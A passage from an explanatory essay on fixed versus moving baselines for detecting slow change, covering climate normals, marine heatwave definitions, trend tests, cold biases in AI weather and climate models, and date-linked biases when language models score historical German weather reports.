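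An earlier version of the network redrew the whole map each year instead of starting from the last one. Its maps looked right because most of the pattern stays the same from year to year, and it scored about 0.88 over four years on a standard measure of fit (R², where 1 is perfect). But in a run from 2018 to 2023, the average degradation on its maps fell by 0.006, while the real average rose by 0.033. The model had the direction of change wrong despite its high fit score. The no-change forecast scores 0.975 one year ahead, so on slowly changing maps a high score is very weak evidence that a model has learned anything about change.

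### Climate normals

Meteorologists have dealt with this conflict for decades, and their solution is to keep more than one baseline. A climate normal is a 30-year average used to judge whether a month was warm or wet for the time of year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, once used periods that did not overlap, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. Under that rule, 1961–1990 would have remained the official normal until the end of 2020. In 2015 the WMO changed the definition to the most recent 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, but it kept 1961–1990 as the standard period for assessing long-term climate change.

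The two periods have different users. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that an energy company forecasting peak demand or a farmer choosing a planting date needs to know what the weather is like now, and that an old average could lead to a bad decision. Someone tracking global warming needs a fixed reference. For the temperature targets of the Paris Agreement, WMO uses an even earlier one, 1850–1900. The year 2020 was about 1.2°C warmer than the average for that period, whereas the current normal already includes 2020 and most of the recent warming.

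Even the updated normal lags behind the present. A forecaster who used the 1991–2020 normal in 2021 was comparing the weather with conditions 15.5 years earlier on average, a lag similar to that of AI weather models that predict the climate of 15 to 20 years ago. The lag will grow to 24.5 years by 2030, then fall back to 15.5 when the next normal replaces this one. The same temperature will then suddenly look closer to normal in any place that has warmed.

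An update can also make the present look warmer. Between the 1981–2010 and 1991–2020 periods, normal temperatures rose in most of the United States but fell in the Northern Plains and Upper Midwest, especially in spring. A spring of any given temperature there now looks slightly warmer relative to normal than it did before the update.

There is no special scientific reason to treat 1961–1990 as a picture of a healthy climate, since the world had already warmed by then. The period's main advantage is that it lets scientists compare results published decades apart. According to PreventionWeb's *Scientists urge more frequent updates 30 year climate baselines*, the proposal behind the change was to keep that period until there was a compelling scientific case for replacing it. This condition makes it harder for the fixed baseline to gradually become a moving one.

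### The dispute over marine heatwaves

Oceanographers have not reached the same agreement. A marine heatwave is a spell of unusually warm water, most commonly defined as at least five days in a row above a threshold temperature. The threshold is the level that only the warmest 10% of days exceeded at that place and time of year during a reference period, or baseline. With a fixed baseline, often 1982–2011, the threshold stays the same from year to year. With a moving baseline, researchers recalculate it each year from the preceding 20 or 30 years. Oceanographers often call this a shifting baseline, but they mean a deliberate choice of method, not the syndrome. A third option is detrending, in which researchers estimate the long-term warming and subtract it before looking for heatwaves.

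The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline makes a very large difference in the Mediterranean, which is warming faster than the global ocean. *Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea* (Rosselló, Pascual and Combes, 2023) compared the two across the whole sea. *Tracking marine heatwaves in the Balearic Sea* (Fernández-Álvarez, Barceló-Llull and Pascual, 2025) added detrending to the comparison and focused on the waters around the Balearic Islands.

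| Measure | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Detrended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean, heatwave days a year, 2002–2021 | 89.0 | 43.1 | not tested |
| Mediterranean, trend in heatwave days | up 5.22 days each year | no significant trend | not tested |
| Balearic Sea, heatwave days in 2022 | 194 | about 142 (39% of the year) | 107 |
| Balearic Sea, later years with more heatwave days than 2003 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

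A heatwave in 2003 killed large numbers of corals, sponges and other animals on the Mediterranean seabed. It looks like an early and fairly modest example of the heatwaves that followed when the baseline is fixed, but Rosselló and colleagues found that with a moving baseline it was the greatest event up to 2021 on every measure they used.

With a moving baseline, steady warming appears only as a constant gap between the current temperature and the baseline. Rosselló and colleagues measured a warming of 0.040°C a year and used a 20-year average, so by the formula for the gap the sea should be about 0.040 × 21/2, or 0.42°C, warmer than its baseline. In their data, 18.2% of days exceeded the threshold, compared with the 10% expected in a stable climate. Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline matters*, created artificial temperature records with gradually accelerating warming and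 found that the share of days above a moving threshold rose from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100.

Rosselló and colleagues also applied both methods to 22 climate models. With the fixed baseline, 90% of the models projected at least 189 heatwave days a year by 2050 even if emissions fell quickly, and at least 240 if emissions kept rising. With the moving baseline, the number of heatwave days stayed roughly constant in both cases. It fell slightly in the low-emissions case, even though the sea would be hotter than it is today, because warming slows in the second half of the century.

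### The case for each baseline

Amaya, Jacox and colleagues argue in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt* (2023) that only the moving baseline should define a heatwave. A heatwave is supposed to be exceptional, and with a fixed baseline much of the ocean will eventually be in one all the time. According to an official US report that used a fixed baseline, the Gulf of Maine was in a marine heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. A fisheries manager could easily take this to mean a rapid series of hot spells, when much of the cause was steady warming.

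People need to respond differently to a short hot spell than to permanent warming. A fishing fleet may stop work for a few weeks during a hot spell, but if the water is warming permanently it may need new fishing grounds, permits and gear. Market squid and sardines, which have short lives, might adapt to slow warming but not to a sudden shock, while some corals might recover from a shock but not from constant heat. Amaya and colleagues also worry that the public will stop paying attention if every year brings an "extreme" heatwave. They would therefore report long-term temperature trends, marine heatwaves, and the two combined ("total heat exposure") under separate names.

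A published reply, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, argues for a fixed baseline. It warns that a moving baseline could give the false impression that extreme temperatures and the damage they do will hardly change. A fixed baseline better matches the more frequent and more severe damage that marine life has suffered. A coral that dies at a certain temperature will still die at that temperature even if the average over the previous 30 years has risen.

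Smith and colleagues, whose team included people from both sides of the debate, warn that methods that remove the long-term warming risk shifting baseline syndrome. They also give practical evidence for a fixed baseline. Coral bleaching and die-offs have become more common, and heatwaves have closed more fisheries, including a $150 million snow crab fishery that shut for the first time in 2022. A heatwave count that excludes the long-term warming doesn't show a matching rise. Closer monitoring may explain some of the increase in reported harm, though fishery closures are hard to overlook. A new definition could also make it look as if scientists had changed their minds about the trend, because 96 of the first 100 results in the team's Google Scholar search for "marine heatwaves" used only a fixed baseline.

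The Mediterranean evidence is mixed. Die-offs between 2015 and 2019 affected about as many kinds of animals as the one in 2003. This fits badly with the moving baseline, which makes 2003 look far worse than the years around 2015. Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues note that both the fixed and the detrended methods identified 2015 and 2017 as intense years, and heat in 2017 led to mass deaths of soft corals. The moving baseline made 2016 more prominent. But because detrending did about as well as the fixed baseline here, the case doesn't show that the definition has to include long-term warming.

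Much of the disagreement is about which animals and decisions matter. A moving baseline comes closer to measuring the risk to species that adapt within a few years, while a fixed baseline comes closer for those that take decades or centuries. Researchers know little about how fast most marine species adapt, so Smith and colleagues consider the fixed baseline the more cautious choice for estimating future damage. They also suggest giving decision-makers results from several baselines, as a best and a worst case.

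Researchers can deal with permanent heatwaves without a moving baseline if they grade heatwaves by how far they exceed the fixed threshold. A sea that is always in at least the mildest category can then still have rare severe events. The problem is also smaller on land, where heatwaves are typically about 5°C warmer than usual, compared with 1°C to 2°C at sea, so they stand out more from the long-term warming.

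Reporting the long-term warming somewhere in the results matters more for noticing decline than what is called a heatwave. Amaya and colleagues would still report the warming, under another name. The Gulf of Maine report took that approach in 2023, using the moving baseline for heatwaves and also giving temperatures against the fixed baseline. A program that published only the moving-baseline count would have the same weakness as the alarm in the fish example.

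Removing a trend is also reasonable when researchers want to know what starts a heatwave. *Marine Heatwaves in the Arabian Sea* (2026) subtracts the linear warming from 1982 to 2023 before looking for weather patterns behind individual events. Researchers who subtract the warming this way have to calculate it first, so they can also report it, whereas a moving average removes the trend without anyone calculating it.

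### Methods that find slow change

The most direct method estimates the trend from the whole record. Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues first removed the seasonal cycle from 42 years of daily temperatures in the Balearic Sea. They then used the Theil–Sen method, which finds the slope between every pair of measurements and takes the median, so a few extreme values have little influence. To check that the trend was not due to chance, they used a version of the Mann–Kendall test, which counts how often later values exceed earlier ones. Their version accounts for the tendency of warm days to follow one another. The sea had warmed by 0.036°C a year, or about 1.5°C over the period.

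The estimated warming trend depends on how researchers prepare the data. A straight-line fit to the raw temperatures gave 0.042°C a year. Moving the start and end of the record from January and December to May, when the sea is near its yearly average, lowered the estimate to 0.030°C a year. Both estimates show warming, but a weaker trend or a shorter record might have left even the direction in doubt.

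A trend test needs either a long record or many places to average over. In Ceará, the yearly changes in a single cell had an average of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.053. If each year's change were independent of the last, the average would reach twice its standard error only after about 4 × (0.053/0.005)² years, or roughly 450. The satellite record covers 24 years, which is why extending each cell's own trend gave the worst forecasts. Averaging over about 30,000 cells cancels most of the yearly variation and makes the rise easy to see. A monitoring system that checks each place separately could therefore miss a decline that is obvious in the regional average.

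Another method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small differences instead of judging each one alone. In the fish example, the stock is 5.5 below its moving baseline every year. Suppose the program subtracts 2 each year to allow for chance and adds up the rest. The total is 3.5 after one year, 7 after two and 10.5 after three, so it passes a limit of 10 in the third year. Chance differences tend to cancel out over time, while a steady decline keeps raising the total. But if the designers set the allowance above 5.5, the total would never build up.

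Guan and colleagues describe CUSUM as effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes, and researchers have used it to detect changes in the sound recordings that a COVID-19 detection model received. It needs a sensible expected value, a limit that does not cause constant false alarms, and a running total that staff do not reset whenever they retrain the model. Staff cannot check whether predictions are still correct until they know what happened to the patients, which may take a long time. In the meantime, they can compare incoming data with older data, but many changes in the data do not make the predictions worse.

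Someone could use a moving baseline to hide a decline, which is another reason to keep a fixed baseline alongside it.

A fixed baseline needs old measurements that researchers can compare with new ones. Satellite records of sea temperature begin only in the early 1980s, after the ocean had already warmed, and different versions of the record differ considerably for that first decade. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that a reference period starting in the 1990s may be more reliable, even though it would include more warming in the baseline. Detrending is also difficult, because researchers must first decide what shape the trend has. If warming speeds up and they subtract a straight line, their results can show changes in heatwaves that never happened.

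When no measurements exist from before a decline, scientists can sometimes calculate a baseline. *Global warming behind surge in extreme marine heatwaves*, a news release from the International Space Science Institute, describes a study that reconstructed how warm the sea would have been since 1940 in a stable climate. Measured against that baseline, days of extreme ocean heat rose from about 15 a year in the 1940s to nearly 50, and almost half of the marine heatwaves between 2000 and 2020 would not have occurred without global warming. The accuracy of such a baseline depends on the model used to calculate it, and few fish stocks or forests have models as well tested as climate models.

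Forecasting models need their own tests because ordinary error scores barely reflect a slow trend. Da Silva and Bandeira recommend comparing a model with both a simple forecast that includes the average trend and one that assumes no change. They also recommend measuring how well the model's predicted changes match the actual ones. The network that redrew the map each year clearly failed this second check, since the correlation between its predicted changes and the actual ones was slightly below zero.

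## Weather models that predict the climate of 15 to 20 years ago

An AI weather model can acquire a baseline from the years it is trained on, without anyone setting one. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places and hours that nobody measured. The result is a complete map of the atmosphere every few hours for decades.

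Training works much as it does for a language model, except that the AI model receives the map for one moment and predicts the map some hours later. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, usually the squared error. To forecast ten days ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting map and repeats the step.

If a starting map could lead to several outcomes, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. The model can only learn that average from its training years. Suppose the map doesn't show whether ice covers a stretch of polar sea. Ice usually covered it in the training years, so the model predicts very cold air there even after the ice has gone. A simple formula gives the general idea:

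forecast = m + r(x − m)

Here m is the average temperature of the training years, x is the actual temperature, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much can be inferred about x from the starting map. If r is 0.8 and the climate warms by one degree, the forecasts will be 0.2 degrees too cold on average. The errors cancel out over the training years, so the average error there does not show this bias. Real models are far more complicated, but this is what researchers mean by a pull towards the training average.

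### Winters that come out too cold

In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) tested two weather models for a bias toward past climate. NVIDIA's FourCastNet was trained on data from 1979–2015 and Huawei's Pangu-Weather on data from 1979–2017, periods centered on 1997 and 1998 respectively. They compared the models' forecasts with ERA5 for the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025, over all land except Antarctica and Greenland.

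Both models' forecasts were too cold. FourCastNet's average error was −0.35 °C two days ahead and −0.45 °C nine days ahead, and Pangu-Weather's was −0.26 °C and −0.07 °C. When Landsberg and Barnes searched ERA5 for the five-year period that best matched the forecasts, they typically found one 15 to 20 years earlier. In the eastern United States, the best match was 20 to 25 years earlier. A forecast that simply repeated the weather of nine days before matched the right period.

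The evidence for a cold bias is stronger than the evidence for a lag of 15 to 20 years. The test winters were the most recent in the record, so the search could only return the same period or an earlier one, and even random errors would have looked like a lag. An average error of 0.07 K also seems small for 15 years of warming. The forecasts started from a US weather analysis rather than ERA5, and differences between the two may have contributed to the bias.

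Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's hottest tenth of forecasts were 0.91 K too cold, and Pangu-Weather's were 0.34 K too cold. In the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu-Weather was 0.12 K too warm. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the training data contained too little modern heat. In that data, temperatures cold enough to rank in the coldest tenth of 2020–2025 were two to three times as common as temperatures hot enough to rank in the hottest tenth.

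Averaging could produce much the same pattern even if the training data had no particular shortage of hot weather, because a model that predicts averages avoids extremes at both ends. If FourCastNet's forecasts were all 0.45 K too cold and averaging also pulled in each end of the range by 0.45 K, the hottest tenth would be 0.90 K too cold and the coldest tenth would be right. For Pangu-Weather, a cold shift of 0.07 K and a narrowing of 0.23 K at each end would give errors of −0.30 K in the hottest tenth and +0.16 K in the coldest. Both results are close to the real errors. The older climate in the training data would then explain the overall shift, and averaging would explain why the cold bias is larger in hot weather.

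### A test from both sides

A model's forecasts could also be too cold because of ordinary model error. To tell this apart from a pull towards the training years, researchers also need to test the model in a colder climate, where the pull should make its forecasts too warm. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, had already done this with Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS. They ran a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 that was about 1.5 K warmer than 2023.

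All three models forecast the weather skillfully in all three climates, so they had learned much that doesn't depend on the decade. But in 1955 the AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by about 0.3 K over ten days, towards the climate of their training years. In 2049 the AIFS forecasts cooled by 0.04 K a day. GraphCast's global average temperature stayed about right, but only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, the pattern of drift closely resembled the climate change between 2023 and 2049 in reverse. All three models' forecasts also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost ice that was not included in the models' inputs.

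Pangu-Weather's forecasts cooled in every climate, by 0.03 K a day in 1955 and 2023 and by 0.07 K a day in 2049. Some of the cold bias that Landsberg and Barnes measured is therefore probably an ordinary model error, but the faster cooling in the warmer climate suggests that the forecasts are also pulled toward the climate of the training data.

### Why carbon dioxide levels were not enough

Giving a model the amount of carbon dioxide in the air does not always correct its bias toward a past climate. Landsberg and Barnes tested one such model, ACE2 from the Allen Institute for AI, which can simulate many decades of climate. Its developers trained it on 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022, and kept 1996–2010 for testing. In the winters of those test years, ACE2 was still 0.35 K too cold over land. Its temperatures best matched those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the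 eastern United States.

This result is more telling because the test years lay between two training periods. ACE2 had been trained on both cooler and warmer years, with both lower and higher carbon dioxide levels, so it did not have to predict a climate outside that range. But most of its training years were early, with an average of about 1975, and its predictions erred toward that earlier climate. The errors were largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most. Unlike the weather models, ACE2 had larger errors for the coldest temperatures than for the hottest. Across much of the Northern Hemisphere, the coldest temperatures had also warmed more.

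Landsberg and Barnes don't establish why including carbon dioxide as an input didn't remove the bias. A likely reason is that ACE2 learns by predicting six hours ahead, and the carbon dioxide level makes almost no difference to the weather over that time. Learning its effect correctly would therefore barely improve the training score. Similarly, the desertification forecasts for Ceará lost almost no accuracy over one year by ignoring the trend.

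Carbon dioxide can also mislead a model, because its level rises steadily and the model can use it as a clock to memorize when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). For this reason, the organizers of a comparison of eight AI climate models from six groups ruled out carbon dioxide as an input (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026, *AIMIP Phase 1*). With minor exceptions, developers trained the models only on data from 1979–2014. The models then had to simulate 1979–2024 from the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice.

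Most models predicted temperatures that were too low when tested on the last ten years. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) gives the average temperature bias for seven of them. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Training years (K) | Test years (K) | Change (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| ArchesWeather | +0.14 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
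| DLESyM | −0.19 | −0.40 | −0.21 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | +0.16 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| MD-1.5 | −0.47 | −1.15 | −0.68 |
| ACE2.1 | +0.09 | −0.60 | −0.69 |
| cBottle | +0.09 | −0.65 | −0.74 |
| Average | −0.02 | −0.45 | −0.43 |

Every model's bias shifted toward cold, but some shifted nearly five times as far as others, so the size of the shift depends a great deal on how developers build the model. ACE2.1, a version of ACE2 without carbon dioxide, failed to reproduce the warming trend that an earlier version with carbon dioxide had captured. Including carbon dioxide evidently helps, though it doesn't remove the bias.

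These errors are not large for climate models. Five physics-based models in the same study had biases from −0.86 K to +2.82 K. The AI models' errors were unusual because they all moved in one direction as the climate changed. In a harsher test, Henn and colleagues made the sea surface 4 K warmer everywhere. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 implausibly predicted cooling over land, while NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM responded much like a physics-based model.

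### The dispute over record heat

If a model is pulled towards older weather, it should do worst when the weather breaks records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded every ERA5 temperature for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records over land, counting each grid square and time separately.

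On ordinary days, most of the AI models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES was better for record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models forecast too few records, and they underestimated records more when the margin was larger, as if they had a soft upper limit near the hottest weather in their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with unprecedented weather.

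Their critics reply that a single-value forecast trained on squared error is supposed to be an average. Suppose tomorrow's high has a three-in-four chance of being 36°C and a one-in-four chance of being 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best average forecast is 37.5°C. It never predicts a record and is 4.5 degrees too low on every day that reaches 42°C, even though the forecaster knew exactly how likely a record was. A probabilistic forecast, which gives the chance of each outcome, would have included the one-in-four chance of a record. HRES sometimes shows 42°C because it forecasts one physically possible future.

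Testing only on days that broke records also favors any model that predicts records too freely, because nobody counts its false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted them for 2022. Their results for heat records, averaged over forecasts one to ten days ahead, show how differently the models behave:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
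|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but predicted one and a half times as many as occurred. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and that the ranking depended on how heavily a score penalized misses and false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that AI forecasts were more informative than physics-based ones in most settings after both received the same statistical correction. Zhang and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection with a separate comparison limited to cases in which both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

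Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the mismatch by comparing probabilistic forecasts with each other. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble consists of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The AI model WeatherNext 2 also produces many forecasts, 64 in this test. For heat records over land in 2022, 39–45% exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it looked. Only 9–17% exceeded every WeatherNext 2 forecast. (This is a lenient definition of a miss, since one forecast in 64 is enough to avoid it, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.)

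Much of that difference arose because the physics-based forecasts were too similar to one another, which forecasters can correct. After a standard statistical adjustment based on past errors, the ensemble missed only 9–16% of records. But the adjusted ensemble predicted too many records, and the AI models still scored better when Wessel and colleagues also counted false alarms. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models had a smaller advantage over the unadjusted ensemble, missing 50–52% of records compared with 62–63%.

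The heat records themselves are also uncertain. For the 2022 test, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models no longer consistently performed better.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four probabilistic AI models mostly beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference. But for heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. The model mainly avoided false alarms, which is useful but isn't the same as predicting the records themselves better.

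Together these studies show that AI models do not always forecast record heat worse than physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar problems because they learn from the same history, but in 2022 they did no worse than physics-based models. Wessel and colleagues say, however, that their results don't rule out difficulties in conditions beyond the training data. They tested a version of WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, so the climate had little time to change between the training period and the test.

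The argument about averages also does not explain the cold bias in winter forecasts, because Landsberg and Barnes averaged over all winter days, not just those that turned out hot. A forecast that predicted the average perfectly would be too low on the hottest days and too high on others, but its overall bias would be zero.

### An older normal, and what retraining does to it

This is the reverse of the error that Pauly described. A weather model trained on data from 1979–2017 produces forecasts that lean towards the older climate in that data, even after the climate has changed. Anyone who used those forecasts as the standard for a normal winter would correctly find today's winters warm.

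A weather model's bias toward an earlier climate would still be a poor way to preserve a baseline. The model's normal is the average of its training years, and the climate had already warmed by 1979, when those years begin. The bias also does harm, because people rely on forecasts to prepare for current heat.

Retraining on newer data should reduce the cold bias and would move the model's normal forward. If developers extended Pangu-Weather's training period by eight years, to 2025, without dropping earlier years, the center of that period would move only four years, from 1998 to 2002, and the model would fall further behind a warming climate. Dropping the oldest years would keep the lag constant, as with a moving baseline, but the model would lose examples of rare weather.

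Developers can also correct a model continuously. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, trained the model Aurora on weather data from 1959–1968 and ran it on data from 1969–2022. Without updates, the mean squared error of its six-hour temperature forecasts rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K². A version that learned from each new forecast error stayed near 0.25 K². Climate change doesn't explain all of that advantage, since some of it was there from the start, but the gap between the two versions more than doubled.

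Part of the correction is a running memory of recent errors at each place. It has a half-life of seven days, so an error counts half as much after a week and less than a thousandth as much after ten weeks. Xiong and colleagues also tried half-lives of one, 30 and 90 days, but seven days gave the best forecasts overall. Choosing the half-life for accuracy alone therefore produced a memory that keeps almost nothing from one summer to the next.

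However, the original Aurora remains unchanged inside the updated system, and anyone can still run it without the corrections. Its yearly temperature errors rose as the world's temperatures moved further from those of 1959–1968 (a correlation of 0.84). An old model kept this way can serve as a rough fixed baseline, but developers lose that baseline if they discard the old version whenever they release a better one.

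## Language models reading five centuries of weather reports

Historians rely on chronicles, diaries and other old records to learn about the weather before thermometers. Language models could do much of the reading, but only if they judge a report from 1600 by the same standard as one from 1950. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested six models on German weather reports from five centuries. The more recent the report, the warmer the models' answers were relative to experts' scores.

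The experts use an index that the historian Christian Pfister introduced in 1984. They score each month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to a local historical baseline, so a mild January can score higher than a cool July. They calibrate the scale using years that also have thermometer readings.

Creanga and Dinu used 702 quotations from tambora.org, a database of dated passages about weather and climate. Most of the quotations are in German, with some in French and Latin. For each of five periods between 1500 and 1899, they drew 60 quotations, 20 each from cold, normal and warm months. They added 402 from 1900–2000, which they had already used in another part of the study and did not balance in this way.

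The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and three Chinese models: DeepSeek v4 Flash, Kimi-K2.6-Fast and Qwen3.7-Plus. Every model received the same instruction to answer with one number on the Pfister scale. They saw no worked examples and at most 800 characters of each quotation. The table gives the average bias, which is the model's number minus the experts'. The last two rows give the slope of a straight line through the biases, in points per century.

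| Period | Quotations | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | 60 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.48 | −0.68 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| 1600–1699 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −0.31 | −0.48 |
| 1700–1799 | 60 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.48 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 1800–1849 | 60 | +0.46 | +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.02 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| 1850–1899 | 60 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.26 | −0.01 | +0.33 | +0.20 |
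| 1900–1949 | 253 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.64 | +0.66 |
| 1950–2000 | 149 | +0.81 | +0.21 | +0.11 | −0.52 | +0.28 | +0.29 |
| Slope | 702 | +0.34 | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| Slope with dates removed | 702 | +0.35 | +0.27 | +0.30 | +0.12 | not tested | not tested |

All six models gave answers that were too cold for reports from before 1800, and five were too warm for every later period. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was almost exactly right on average for the nineteenth century and too cold again after 1950. The overall slope was upward in every model, at 0.13 to 0.34 points a century.

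If a historian used Gemini's uncorrected answers to reconstruct the climate, the slope would add about 1.7 points of false warming over five centuries. This is the opposite of shifting baseline syndrome, which hides long-term change. But the bias fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the twentieth century, which would hide some real warming.

The effect is small for any single report. The year explained 1% to 5% of the variation in a model's errors (r² of 0.01 to 0.05), and the average error was 1.3 to 1.9 points, mostly for reasons unrelated to the date. The slope matters more in an average of thousands of reports, because averaging cancels out random errors but not the slope.

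### A tie with a word count

Creanga and Dinu also compared Gemini with a much simpler method. It counts the words and word pairs in a quotation, gives more weight to those that appear in few quotations, and predicts the index from a weighted sum. They fitted it to 4,022 quotations from 1500–1849 and tested it on reports from 1900 onward. Its predictions and Gemini's each had a correlation of 0.32 with the experts' scores, but Gemini's average error was 1.72 points, almost twice the simpler method's 0.90.

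A constant error does not affect correlation, so a model that scored every month two points too warm would still have a perfect correlation. Gemini's answers for the twentieth century were 0.94 points too warm on average, but this bias explains only part of the gap between Gemini and the word count. Gemini's root-mean-square error was 2.05, and removing the bias leaves √(2.05² − 0.94²), or about 1.8, compared with 1.14 for the word count.

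The rest is most likely because Gemini gives large numbers on weak evidence. The word count's weights come from labeled examples in which a quotation usually reveals little about the month, so its predictions stay near the middle of the scale. Staying near the middle is enough for a low error. The predictions of GHisBERT, a model pretrained on historical German, had almost no correlation with the experts' scores, yet its average error was 0.88, slightly better than the word count's. When Creanga and Dinu showed Gemini three labeled quotations similar to the one being scored, its error fell to 1.44 and its correlation rose to 0.41.

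### Reports that Gemini misjudged

One of Gemini's worst errors was on a report of an ice jam in January 1942. The experts scored the month −3, and Gemini scored it +2.5. River ice often jams when it breaks up, so Gemini's score would make sense if the report described a thaw. But the index covers the whole month, and a brief thaw can occur in a very cold January.

Gemini made the opposite error on a flood report from July 1983, answering about −1 for a month that the experts scored +3. A careful human reader might have made the same mistake from that passage alone, since a flood report may not mention temperature and heavy rain in July more naturally suggests a cool month. Gemini's answer of about −1 for a report of a heatwave in July 1997, another +3 month, is much harder to excuse.

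Two of these three errors are too cold, so they are poor examples of a warm bias. Gemini almost never answered −1 or lower unless the quotation contained an unmistakable cold word, such as *Frost*, *Eis* (ice) or *Schnee* (snow). The upward slope in its errors was also steepest for cold months, at 0.39 points a century, perhaps because later reports more often describe cold indirectly. A newspaper in 1942 might mention coal shortages and late trains instead of the frost that caused them. Gemini would then miss more of the cold in recent reports even if it had no bias about the climate itself.

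### What removing the dates can show

Creanga and Dinu suspected that the models were applying the present-day assumption that the world has warmed. Alternatively, the models might have used each report's date to adjust their answers to the period. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers replaced every four-digit year with a placeholder, deleted phrases such as "Anno Domini" and *im Jahre* ("in the year"), and gave the edited quotations to four of the models.

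The slopes hardly changed, staying between 96% and 122% of their original values (last row of the table). Creanga and Dinu concluded that the models were probably applying a present-day assumption regardless of the report's date.

However, an assumption that applies equally to every report should not produce a slope. Suppose that a month's temperature was T, that the experts' normal temperature is B, that the model's is M, and that each point on the index stands for s degrees. The experts' score is (T − B)/s and the model's is (T − M)/s, so:

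bias = (B − M)/s

If the model's normal is today's climate, M is warmer than B and the bias is negative. If the experts use the same B for all five centuries, the bias is also constant, with no slope. If their B follows the climate of each period, the cold bias shrinks as the climate warms, which gives an upward slope. But the bias reaches zero only when B matches today's climate, and it never becomes positive. Judging old months by today's warmth could therefore explain why the models were too cold before 1800, but not why most were too warm afterwards.

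Creanga and Dinu suggest a somewhat different mechanism, in which knowledge of global warming pushes the models' answers upward. The same push for every report would make all the answers too warm by the same amount. To produce a slope, the push must be stronger for recent reports, so something in the text must still indicate how recent they are.

### Clues that remained in the text

The edited quotations still contained plenty of clues to their dates, including two-digit years, old spellings such as *schney* for *Schnee*, and the layout of nineteenth- and twentieth-century statistical reports. Creanga and Dinu also left in the names of people and places, because the software they tried for finding names labeled "Anno Domini" and the Latin word for May as people.

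Wording alone can date a text fairly well. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions that involve time, describes methods that estimate a document's date from its vocabulary, including one from 2005. Underwood and colleagues trained a small model to date English passages by their style, then used it to date language models' imitations of period writing. On average, it dated GPT-4o's imitations 79 years too late, but those of the much newer GPT-6-Astra only four years too late. A model that can write in the style of 1884 has presumably learned what distinguishes that style. There is also evidence that models can detect anachronisms. In the simple tests in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was right more than 90% of the time about whether statements were anachronistic.

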